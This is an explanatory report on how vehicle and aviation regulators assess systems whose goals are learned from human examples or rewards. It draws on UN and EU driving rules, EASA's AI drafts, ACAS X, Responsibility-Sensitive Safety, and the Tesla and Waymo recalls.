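Developers are therefore most likely to catch a fault-free planner that gives other drivers too little weight by using ISO 21448, and only when that could injure someone. By the time they evaluate hazards, somebody must have written down which outcomes are unacceptable and how often they may happen. Developers can then use ISO/PAS 8800 to apply that decision to the data and the tests. ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, gives guidance on designing and validating Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems as a whole, but developers still have to decide how much braking is too much.

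### The UN regulation

The new UN rules for automated driving systems turn part of this voluntary practice into law for systems at Level 3 and above. UN Regulation 185 is the version for international type approval, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is the version countries can write into national law. Their technical content is the same.

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for vehicle rules, adopted both on 24 June 2026, but Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying agreement, and the regulation takes effect six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of them object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* counts 62 parties, so 13 would have to object. More than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour, so the regulation will almost certainly enter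 into force at the end of January 2027.

Manufacturers will have to satisfy an authority on two main points. The first is the company's safety management system, its procedures for finding and controlling risks from design until the vehicle leaves service, which independent auditors must check. The second is a safety case for the particular driving system, which sets out claims about its safety with supporting arguments and evidence. The case must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to UN News, manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. The American standard UL 4600 gives guidance on building a safety case.

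The rules also contain more direct requirements, summarised in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). The car must avoid collisions, obey traffic law and fall back safely when it cannot continue. Its software may not change how the car drives by learning on the road. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year.

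The rules mostly lack fixed tests with pass marks. Japan's representative told the forum that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. This approach suits learned components, which can pass a published test and fail a slightly different one. But it also means the manufacturer proposes what counts as a bad merge and the authority decides whether to accept it.

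In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. According to the same session reports, some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. Writing a rule leads people to discuss such questions openly, whereas a planner trained on recordings picks up whatever consideration the recorded drivers gave to animals.

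### European approval and American self-certification

Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add Regulation 185 to its type-approval system soon. Since 2022 the EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles, which also require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Those rules limit each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* made it possible to lift that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. In one of the tests, which resembles the merge planner's problem, a second vehicle reaches a merging area at about the same time as the automated car, which must stop or yield and respect the right of way. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

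Right-of-way rules can determine who goes first but not how much the other driver may have to slow down. This hardly matters in a car park at walking pace. To test motorway merging in the same way, an authority would have to choose a figure for acceptable braking, and would thereby write part of the requirement that the developers lacked.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards that mainly cover equipment and crash protection. The merge planner could meet all of them whatever the value of *b*. NHTSA can investigate a dangerous defect and seek a recall, but usually only after the cars are on the road.

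Federal rules are changing slowly. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) asked for comments on how 81 existing standards apply to unconventional vehicles, such as those with automated driving systems. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked whether the UN draft conflicted with American standards or would hold back innovation. In May, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reported that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. The United States voted for the global regulation in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The vote commits the country to start considering the regulation for domestic use, but it can decline to adopt it if it explains why.

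### How Tesla's end-to-end system reached European roads

An end-to-end driving model is a network that turns camera images more or less directly into a path for the car, with no separate planner whose weights an engineer could read. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), recently renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, is the best-documented case of such a model going through European approval. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave it provisional approval for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026.

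RDW approved the system as driver assistance. It can steer, change lanes and merge by itself, but it is Level 2, so the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for it, and Regulation 185 will not apply.

The system did not fit Regulation 171 either. Tesla applied under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that existing rules do not accommodate. Ford had used the same article for its hands-off motorway system. In Tesla's *Article 39*, the company says that its network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans" and is therefore incompatible with traditional rules-based regulation. Tesla requested five exemptions, including permission for the car to start manoeuvres itself without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, and permission to exceed the speed limit in some cases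 to keep up with traffic.

Tesla supported its application mainly with driving results. It reported that cars using the system had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on road type, than Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Its test drivers also covered 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collision that Tesla attributed to the system. By the 3/n rule, that supports a rate of such collisions no higher than about one per 264,000 miles when a trained driver is ready to intervene.

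The larger comparison comes from North America. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, time of day or traffic density, and that drivers may switch the system on when driving is easy. RDW has also said that the American and European versions of the system are not comparable, which makes the North American collision rates weaker evidence for Europe.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an assessment that lasted more than 18 months and included over 1,000 of RDW's own test runs on tracks and public roads. RDW also checked Tesla's statistics and compared European test vehicles using the system with recent Teslas that lacked it. It concluded that the system was at least as safe as other driver assistance, because the car monitors its driver continuously and strictly. RDW was therefore judging the network and an attentive driver together.

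After approval, RDW required monthly safety reports instead of the usual annual ones. In June it said that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with no relevant incidents. That is about 15 million miles, roughly one-eighteenth of the distance needed to show a human-like fatality rate under the RAND result.

The tests and accident figures don't show whether the network learned the right trade-offs. Tesla's main lane-change results count minor collisions, forward-collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, and show large improvements over human drivers. But the warnings and emergency braking mostly respond to hazards ahead of the Tesla. If the Tesla cuts in and the driver behind brakes hard enough to avoid a crash, all three counts may stay the same.

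The speeding exemption shows the problem more clearly. Tesla examined 708 samples of European driving in which the system had exceeded the speed limit, and reported that in 98% of the high-speed cases the car was going no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. This is good evidence that the network matches what other drivers do, but not that the car should break the speed limit, which is a written requirement.

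The approved version of Tesla's FSD could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW accepted Tesla's request to reduce the margin to 10%. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, this lowered the maximum from 150 km/h to 110 km/h. An authority can check such a cap without knowing the network's objective, but the network's training still influences how fast the car goes below the cap.

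The approval remains contested. In April, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objected that the system seemed to go beyond even the planned extension of Regulation 171 (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). Emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and resisted a bill of €365,000 (Lambert, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, 2026). Tesla's pressure is a reason to want other authorities to examine the evidence, although the emails do not show that RDW gave way.

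Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), said in June that it was assessing how safe the system would be in Finnish conditions. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), EU member states may vote on the approval on 15 December.

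## Do the rules reach systems trained on rewards or on human examples?

Tesla trained its network to imitate drivers, and RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, needed an exemption for new technology to approve it. Aviation's draft rules instead sort learned components by training method. They can cover a system that copies people, even though nobody wrote down its goal, but they exclude a system trained on a reward that its developers did write down.

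Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case, describes a program that recommends clearances, the instructions controllers give to pilots. It learns by reinforcement learning over many thousands of simulator runs, with a reward for keeping aircraft safely apart, staying close to planned routes, and avoiding excessive or back-and-forth instructions. The developers of a hypothetical rival could skip the reward and train a network on recordings of what experienced controllers told pilots. Both networks stop learning before they enter service. A certifier can read the first program's reward to see what its developers wanted, but has only the recordings for the second.

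### What the drafts cover

The first issue of ED-324 will apply only to supervised learning from data collected beforehand. SAE International and EUROCAE say this restriction is meant to limit risk, and they leave reinforcement learning to a second issue. EUROCAE plans to publish a report on reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027, described in its title as a "gap analysis". It will identify what the standard does not cover, so guidance will come later.

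EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, go a little further and also cover unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA plans to cover reinforcement learning later. One reason for the delay is that EASA based the rules on an older document, the 2024 concept paper, which EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* names as the starting point for the rulemaking task.

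EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning only in the proposed third issue of that paper, which was open for comment until 12 August and is not binding.

The table shows how these scopes apply to each possible source of a goal. The entries for goals taken from people follow from the definitions of the training methods.

| Source of the goal | Training method | Draft ED-324 | NPA 2025-07 | Proposed Issue 03 |
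|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Supervised | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Direct copying of people | Supervised | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Reward estimated from people, used in a hand-written planner | Often supervised | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Reward estimated from people, used to train a policy | Reinforcement | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
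| Hand-written reward | Reinforcement | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Supervised learning is a practical place to start because it uses a fixed set of examples, each with an expected answer. Reviewers can inspect the examples, and developers can hold some back for testing. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own examples as it acts, the examples change as it improves, and nobody supplies the right action for each one. Much of the evidence that learning assurance calls for, such as correct labels and a measured error rate, therefore has no direct equivalent in reinforcement learning.

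### Is copying people supervised learning?

A 2021 draft of EASA's *Concept Paper* defined supervised learning in the usual way, as learning from example pairs of inputs and outputs. The network that copies controllers fits this definition because the recordings pair each traffic picture with a clearance. The definition does not require an independent way to tell which clearance was right.

Estimating a reward can fit it too. Return to the merge planner, where pulling out in front of the van has a cost of 2*b* and waiting has a cost of 4*a*. Developers might assume that drivers usually choose the cheaper option but sometimes do not:

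P(driver pulls out) = 1 / (1 + e^(2b − 4a))

If *a* and *b* are both 1, the formula predicts that 88% of drivers pull out. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, it predicts 12%. The developers adjust the weights until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. This is logistic regression, a form of supervised learning. It is less clear whether the fitting counts as supervised learning when each recording is a long series of actions, because it may then involve solving a planning problem repeatedly. If the developers use the finished reward to train a policy by trial and error, they are doing reinforcement learning, which is outside the scope of ED-324.

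The observation is correct as far as the definitions go. But a component within the standard's scope must still meet the standard's requirements, and a copied policy has difficulty meeting them at three points.

EASA expects developers to show that their data are correctly labelled, but "correctly" can be ambiguous when the labels record human decisions. A photograph of a taxiway is correctly labelled "sign" if and only if it shows a sign. For a recorded clearance, a correct label could mean either that the label matches what the controller said or that the controller gave a good instruction. Developers can easily show that the label matches, but to show that the instruction was good, they need a standard for good instructions, which they lacked to begin with.

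The distinction matters even when every controller in the recordings is competent. Suppose two aircraft are heading towards each other, and half the controllers turned one of them 20 degrees left while the other half turned it 20 degrees right. Either turn avoids a collision. A network trained to minimise the average squared difference from the recorded turns would recommend zero degrees, the average of the two, and send the aircraft straight on. This would happen even though every label was accurate and the training correctly minimised the error.

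Test results are also harder to interpret. A clearance changes the traffic that the copying network handles next, whereas the taxiway network's answer for one image does not affect the next image. Suppose each of the copying network's instructions has a 0.1% chance of being one that no controller would give, and the network gives 100 instructions in a shift. The chance of at least one such instruction is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. The aircraft may then be in an arrangement that no controller would have created and no recording contains. The 0.1% error rate came from situations that human controllers had produced, so it is weak evidence of what the network will do next.

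The remaining problem is the same as for the merge planner. Developers can require that the assistant never bring two aircraft closer than the legal minimum separation, but they might not be able to specify how many extra miles one flight should travel to spare another a delay. Learning assurance would then document only how the network learned to make that tradeoff.

### What would a reward-trained system have to show?

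Suppose the assistant's written reward subtracts 100 points if two aircraft come too close and one point for each extra mile flown. A 1% risk of aircraft coming too close then carries the same expected penalty as one extra mile, so the assistant scores better on average by taking that risk whenever it saves more than a mile. A reviewer can object to those two numbers before anyone trains a network.

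However, the reward only partly determines the behaviour. Senczyszyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, presents tests of an agent that had to keep a minimum distance from obstacles. The agent succeeded in every run under the conditions it had trained for, in 90% of runs with a new type of obstacle, and in 55% of runs in heavy wind. After the developers added wind to the training, the success rate in wind rose to 95%.

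The agent succeeded in calm conditions, which suggests that it performed poorly in wind mainly because its training environment had none. For a reward-trained system, the environment plays much the same role as the data set in supervised learning, so a reviewer needs to know what it contains. The improved agent still failed in one run out of twenty, which would be far too often for most aviation functions. The testers found the problem only because they thought to try wind. Senczyszyn lists two other countermeasures, a better reward function and limits on what the agent may do.

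The last gap is between the simulator and real operations. In the teaching case, the controllers' assistant trains on simulated aircraft positions but works with live radar and flight plans. A simulator can supply a perfect position for every aircraft, while radar data can arrive late or not at all. Developers can add such faults to the simulator, but they then need evidence that the simulated faults resemble the real ones.

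EASA's announcement of its third issue gives no detail on how developers should justify a reward. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the paper's opening chapters, reports that developers would have to show that their training scenarios, as well as their data, are correct, complete and representative. Omitting a wind scenario would make the scenarios incomplete, just as omitting rainy photographs would make the data incomplete. Researchers have proposed their own frameworks, such as the one in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025).

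### The precedent of ACAS X

Regulators have already accepted a system whose behaviour comes from minimising penalties for bad outcomes. Airliners carry equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. In the older version, TCAS II, engineers wrote the rules for these alerts by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they gave each outcome a penalty and had a computer work out the rules. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos of MIT Lincoln Laboratory describe the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012).

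The engineers describe an encounter by a few quantities, including the difference in altitude, each aircraft's climb rate and the time until they pass. A probability model describes how the aircraft might move over the next second and how the pilot might respond to an instruction. The main penalties are a large one for a near miss, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and smaller ones for alerting the pilots or reversing an earlier instruction.

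The computer starts at the moment when the aircraft pass, where it knows the cost of every situation, and works backwards one second at a time. For each situation *s* it finds the lowest expected cost *J*:

J(s) = min over actions a of [ cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

The sum runs over every situation *s′* that could follow. The cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the average cost of what comes next, assuming the system continues to choose well. This procedure, called dynamic programming, has the same kind of objective as reinforcement learning but calculates the answer from a model instead of finding it by trial and error. The result is a large table of costs. In flight, the equipment estimates where the aircraft are, looks up the cost of each possible instruction and gives the one with the lowest cost.

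Changing the penalties assigned to alerts and near misses can change when the system alerts. In an invented example, a near miss has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.01. If the system alerts now, there is a 0.1% chance of a near miss, so the expected penalty is 0.011. If it waits a second, there is a 90% chance that the other aircraft levels off and no alert is necessary. Otherwise the system has to alert late, with a 7% chance of a near miss and an expected penalty of 0.08. Waiting therefore has an expected penalty of 0.008, so the system waits. If the penalty for an alert were only 0.005, the expected penalty would be 0.006 for alerting at once and 0.0075 for waiting, so the system would alert.

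Waiting makes a near miss seven times as likely in this example, but alerting at once would disturb the pilots unnecessarily nine times out of ten. Too many needless alerts can make pilots distrust the system. Physics doesn't determine how many needless alerts are acceptable to prevent one near miss, just as it doesn't determine how hard a merging car may make a van brake, so ACAS X also needed people's preferences.

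The developers set the costs by trial and revision. They chose a set of costs, calculated the table and ran it through large numbers of simulated encounters, counting near misses, alerts and reversals. Pilots and other stakeholders judged whether the alerts were acceptable, without having to specify the cost of an alert. The developers then changed the costs and calculated the table again.

Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer made this kind of tuning more systematic in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization* (2015). They ask an expert to choose between pairs of designs and infer the weights from the answers. Suppose that, over a million simulated encounters, one design produces 10 near misses and 50,000 alerts, and another 12 near misses and 40,000 alerts. An expert who prefers the second accepts two more near misses to avoid 10,000 alerts, and so considers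 one near miss no worse than 5,000 alerts. Each further answer narrows the range. A Bayesian method assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, so one careless answer does not rule out the expert's true weights. It can also choose the most informative pair to show next.

This is an inferred objective in the same sense as the merge planner's, but in 2018 the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published a standard for the airliner version (DO-385 in the United States, ED-256 in Europe) that contains the algorithm and the finished tables. A manufacturer programs the algorithm, loads the tables and shows that its equipment gives the expected outputs in a set of test encounters. It does not have to estimate the costs again or defend them. The algorithm itself also includes some costs, for example to discourage instructions to descend close to the ground, and the standard fixes those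 too.

The committee thus standardised the logic that the optimisation produced, and manufacturers verify their equipment against it like any other written requirement. Many organisations had already validated that logic in the open by examining the same design and comparing its performance in simulation with that of TCAS II. The precedent is encouraging for inferred objectives in general, but less so for a car maker that estimates its own weights from private recordings, because no outside group has agreed that the resulting merges are acceptable.

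ACAS X also shows how reward-based behaviour can enter the scope of ED-324. The tables for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce them in about three megabytes. This is supervised learning, with the tables supplying the correct answers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) recounts how other researchers then used a program called Reluplex to check early versions of these networks against ten properties. One is that the network must not give the all-clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex either finds a situation that breaks the property or proves that none exists, a proof that no finite set of tests can provide. The proof covers only the properties written down and does not examine the original costs.

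Developers of the controllers' assistant could take the same route by training one network with reinforcement learning, then training a second on its recommendations. The second network would meet the definition of supervised learning, although the first would not. A certifier should then ask why the first network's recommendations count as correct labels. ACAS Xu's developers could point to a table that experts had already examined, but the assistant's developers could point only to a network that the standard excludes.

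### Learning after approval

All the systems described so far are what the FAA calls "learned", meaning their weights are fixed before they enter service. A "learning" system, whose weights keep changing in service, is harder to certify because test results apply only to the weights that were tested. If the controllers' assistant adjusted its weights every night, the evidence gathered before approval would be about a network no longer in use.

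A manufacturer can still improve a learned system by retraining it at the factory and releasing a new version. EASA warns that learned systems can be sensitive to such updates. It asks for monitoring for declining performance and for configuration control, which means knowing exactly which version is in use. In aviation, a modification that appreciably affects how an aircraft operates is a major change to its approved design, and an authority or an organisation authorised by it must approve the change first. For cars, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, to have the approval extended.

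These procedures suit an update that goes to everyone but fit badly if each user gets a different system. Suppose some owners find the merge planner too timid, and the manufacturer wants each car to learn *b* from the way its owner drives. If the car adjusts *b* by itself, the UN ban on learning on the road would probably rule it out. If the manufacturer estimates *b* for each owner and sends out the result, every owner's value is a design change.

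Approving a range of values in advance would be more practical. With *a* fixed at 1, the manufacturer might ask for approval of any *b* from 1.5 to 3. A car at the lower end would pull out in front of the van from the earlier example, while a car at the upper end would wait. A lower *b* always makes the planner more willing to impose braking, so engineers could look for the most aggressive merges at 1.5. They would find that the planner would impose braking of up to 6.7 m/s² to avoid a ten-second wait, so they would still need the separate limit of 3 m/s². They would also test the upper end, where a car might wait until the slip road runs out. Once the range was approved, the owner could choose any value in it as a setting without new approval.

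A network that copies its owner has no such number to limit. Each owner's network would be a separate model, and measuring its agreement with that owner to within 1.6 percentage points would take 10,000 recorded merges. Someone who joins a motorway twice a day would need almost 14 years to supply them. The manufacturer would do better to train three or four fixed networks with different driving styles, test each one thoroughly and let owners choose among them.

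## What replaces a written objective when a car learns to drive from people?

Suppose a manufacturer trains one cautious merging network and one assertive one, both on recordings of human drivers. An authority has no written objective to check either network against, but it can compare the car's driving with an external benchmark. Regulators and companies use three: a mathematical model of a good driver, written rules about distance, and the crash record of human drivers.

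### The competent and careful driver

UN Regulation 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h while a person stays ready to take over. These systems must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide which collisions are preventable, engineers can simulate how a "competent and careful" human driver would have handled the same situation. The regulation offers two models of this driver as guidance.

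The driver in the first model can only brake. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h when a van at 80 km/h starts to cut in from the next lane. The modelled driver begins to perceive the risk once the van has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. Perception takes 0.4 seconds, and another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

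The car is gaining on the van at 5.6 m/s, so it closes 6.4 metres before the modelled driver brakes, 2.9 metres while the braking builds up, and 0.7 metres before the speeds match, for a total of 10 metres. The collision was preventable, and the car should have avoided it, if the van was more than 10 metres ahead when it left the centre of its lane. At a shorter distance, the modelled driver would have hit the van too.

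The driver in the second model anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it, at up to 4 m/s² for comfortable braking and 6 m/s² in an emergency. This driver also allows for the van braking suddenly at 7 m/s². In the same situation, the driver would start braking gently if the van cut in within about 86 metres.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) compared both models with real people. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, a slower vehicle cut in and the driver avoided a crash by braking. The first model braked later than the human in 27 cases, three of which ended in a crash, and did not brake at all in four others. The second model braked earlier than the human in 28 cases, which the researchers think may be too careful.

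The use of near-crashes probably explains little of the difference. Drivers in near-crashes avoided a collision, so these cases could make people look better than they are, but only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. A car could apparently match the first model and still react worse than an ordinary attentive driver. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) shows that a test's result also depends on the speeds and distances testers choose for each scenario.

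Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses its own model. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a reference driver called NIEON, who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. NIEON's response time varies with how quickly the danger develops, and Waymo fitted it to data from human drivers who were watching the road. The company compares how often its own system and NIEON would collide, and how often they would injure someone. Waymo sets the pass mark itself and can make the test stricter by shortening NIEON's response time.

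Manufacturers may get similar freedom under the new UN regulation on automated driving. A proposed change to its guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have them explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. No method would be presumed better than another.

Both Waymo's tests and the UN models concern dangers that someone else creates. In the UN scenarios, another vehicle cuts in, brakes suddenly, or moves aside to reveal an obstacle. The merge planner, by contrast, creates the encounter itself by pulling out in front of the van. A planner could brake very well whenever another driver cut in and still merge rudely.

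Regulation 157's separate rules for lane changes do address courtesy. The system must aim not to make an approaching vehicle slow down, particularly if the lane change is not urgent. If traffic makes slowing the other vehicle necessary, that vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² or come closer than the distance the automated car travels in one second. Suppose the car is changing lanes at 80 km/h and a van is approaching from behind at 100 km/h. If the car's sensors have had a full view of the van for long enough, the regulation allows the van 0.4 seconds before it starts to brake. The van closes 2.2 metres in that time and 5.1 metres while braking, and the car covers 22.2 metres in a second. The van must therefore be at least about 30 metres behind when the car starts to cross the line.

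An authority has therefore already set the kind of limit that the merge planner's developers lacked. But it is only an upper limit, so the ratio of *b* to *a* is still open for any gentler braking. The instruction to aim not to slow the van favours waiting, but the regulation gives no figure for how long the car should wait.

### Rules about distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, uses formulas instead of a modelled driver. Its aim is that an automated car should never cause an accident, which is different from never being in one. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula for the minimum distance between two vehicles in the same lane. With the symbols changed to avoid confusion with the planner's weights, it is:

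distance = v_r × t + ½ × p × t² + (v_r + p × t)² / (2 × q_r) − v_f² / (2 × q_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles. The formula assumes that the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can, at q_f. The rear vehicle accelerates at p for a response time t, then brakes at only q_r. The first two terms give the distance the rear vehicle travels before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front vehicle's braking distance.

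In the merge, the van is the rear vehicle. As before, it travels at 100 km/h and the car at 80 km/h. The van may accelerate at 2 m/s² during a response time of one second, and the car can brake at up to 8 m/s². If the developers assume that the van will then brake at 4 m/s² or more, the car needs a gap of 109 metres. If they assume at least 6 m/s², the gap falls to 72 metres.

Both figures are far above the 30 metres in Regulation 157, and a car that required 109 metres in heavy traffic might never join the motorway. Developers therefore have to choose assumptions that let the car make progress. Assuming weaker braking has much the same effect as raising *b*, because the car waits longer and imposes less on the van. The trade-off between progress and consideration remains, but a reviewer can see part of it in the formula.

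If the distance becomes too short, the car must make the "proper response" defined by RSS, usually braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses formal verification (mathematical proof about a model of a system) to examine whether these responses prevent collisions when one car follows another or two cars meet head-on. Any such proof depends on its assumptions, and on ice the van may not be able to brake at even 4 m/s². *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) adds that the car is not held responsible for a collision caused by another driver's reckless cut-in, and that a proper response can be uncomfortably harsh.

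The standard IEEE 2846 defines a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider about how other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians might reasonably be expected to move (IEEE, 2022). These assumptions are kinematic, covering quantities such as speed and braking. IEEE, the engineering association that publishes the standard, has since approved an amendment and a guide to applying the assumptions. The guide covers ways to find suitable values, but IEEE's working group warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. An authority can use the standard to check whether developers forgot an assumption, but developers must still justify their choice between 4 and 6 m/s².

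These rules test whether a car leaves enough room to avoid causing a collision. They do not test whether it obeys traffic law, so a car that runs a red light on an empty road can still satisfy them. They protect other drivers from discourteous driving only when it leaves too small a gap.

### Crash rates

The most direct measure is how often the cars crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo, compares its cars' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes by human drivers. According to Human Progress's summary, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

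The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, its researchers counted 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Because companies must report much smaller incidents, the researchers had to judge from each report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. They could not calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors, which do not publish their driverless mileage.

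Waymo's latest figures, reported by EVwire, cover 220 million miles through March 2026. The company says it had 45 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction, which implies about three such crashes instead of 48. At more than four million miles a week, Waymo will have passed the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation during the summer, but that calculation also requires that there be no fatal crashes.

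This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions. It covers illegal or inconsiderate driving only when that driving causes a crash, and two American recalls concern behaviour that had caused no known crash.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign when nobody else is around. In October 2020, Tesla released driver-assistance software that did the same. Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) shows that engineers programmed this behaviour as a named function, "Rolling stop", with seven conditions. The driver had to enable it, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be good enough, and every road at the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

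Tesla did not identify who first objected to the rolling-stop function. It discussed the function with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall the next day. A software update then disabled the function in 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and Insurance Journal (2022) quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying "there were no safety issues". But Green Car Reports notes that rolling stops violate most state laws.

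The function would probably have satisfied all three yardsticks. A careful driver has no collision to avoid at an empty intersection, the distance rules do not apply when no one is near, and there were no crashes to count. It violated only a written traffic rule that many people ignore.

Tesla could switch off the rolling-stop function because it was separate code. A network trained on ordinary drivers could pick up the same habit, and its developers would then have to remove rolling stops from the training data or impose a full stop from outside the network. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the software, and Fortune (2023) lists incomplete stops among the reasons. Tesla had already disabled the rolling-stop function, so another part of the software presumably caused them.

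### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why some of its cars stopped and then drove on too early. Engineers had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The updated software sometimes classed a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on.

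The priority given to buses was therefore programmed. Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method was learned, but such methods usually are, so the fault probably came from combining a programmed goal with a learned prediction.

Waymo's monitoring detected a school bus incident on 22 September. An Atlanta television station broadcast a video of another that month, according to Wessling (2025), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*. Good Morning America reported that cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded at least 19 cases. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated its cars to prioritize staying still for a school bus over keeping out of the way. By then the police had issued 12 citations, but there had been no collisions.

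The update did not end the problem. In December, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts despite a request from Texas authorities. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident in Austin. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past.

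In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether Waymo's recall had fixed the school bus defect, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026)). NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

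Human drivers would have been a poor guide here. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin in January, so a network that copied local traffic might have learned to do the same. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses and still decided to recall the software.

### If the results are good, does the objective matter?

There is a serious argument that a learned objective does not need to be validated before a car is approved. Road-safety rules exist mainly to prevent deaths and injuries, and examiners license human drivers without asking how they weigh their own time against a stranger's convenience. If a learned system injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, delaying it until its objective is validated could lead to more deaths. The argument is largely right about crashes for one version of the software in familiar conditions. With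 enough miles on record, knowing *b* would add little to an estimate of the crash rate.

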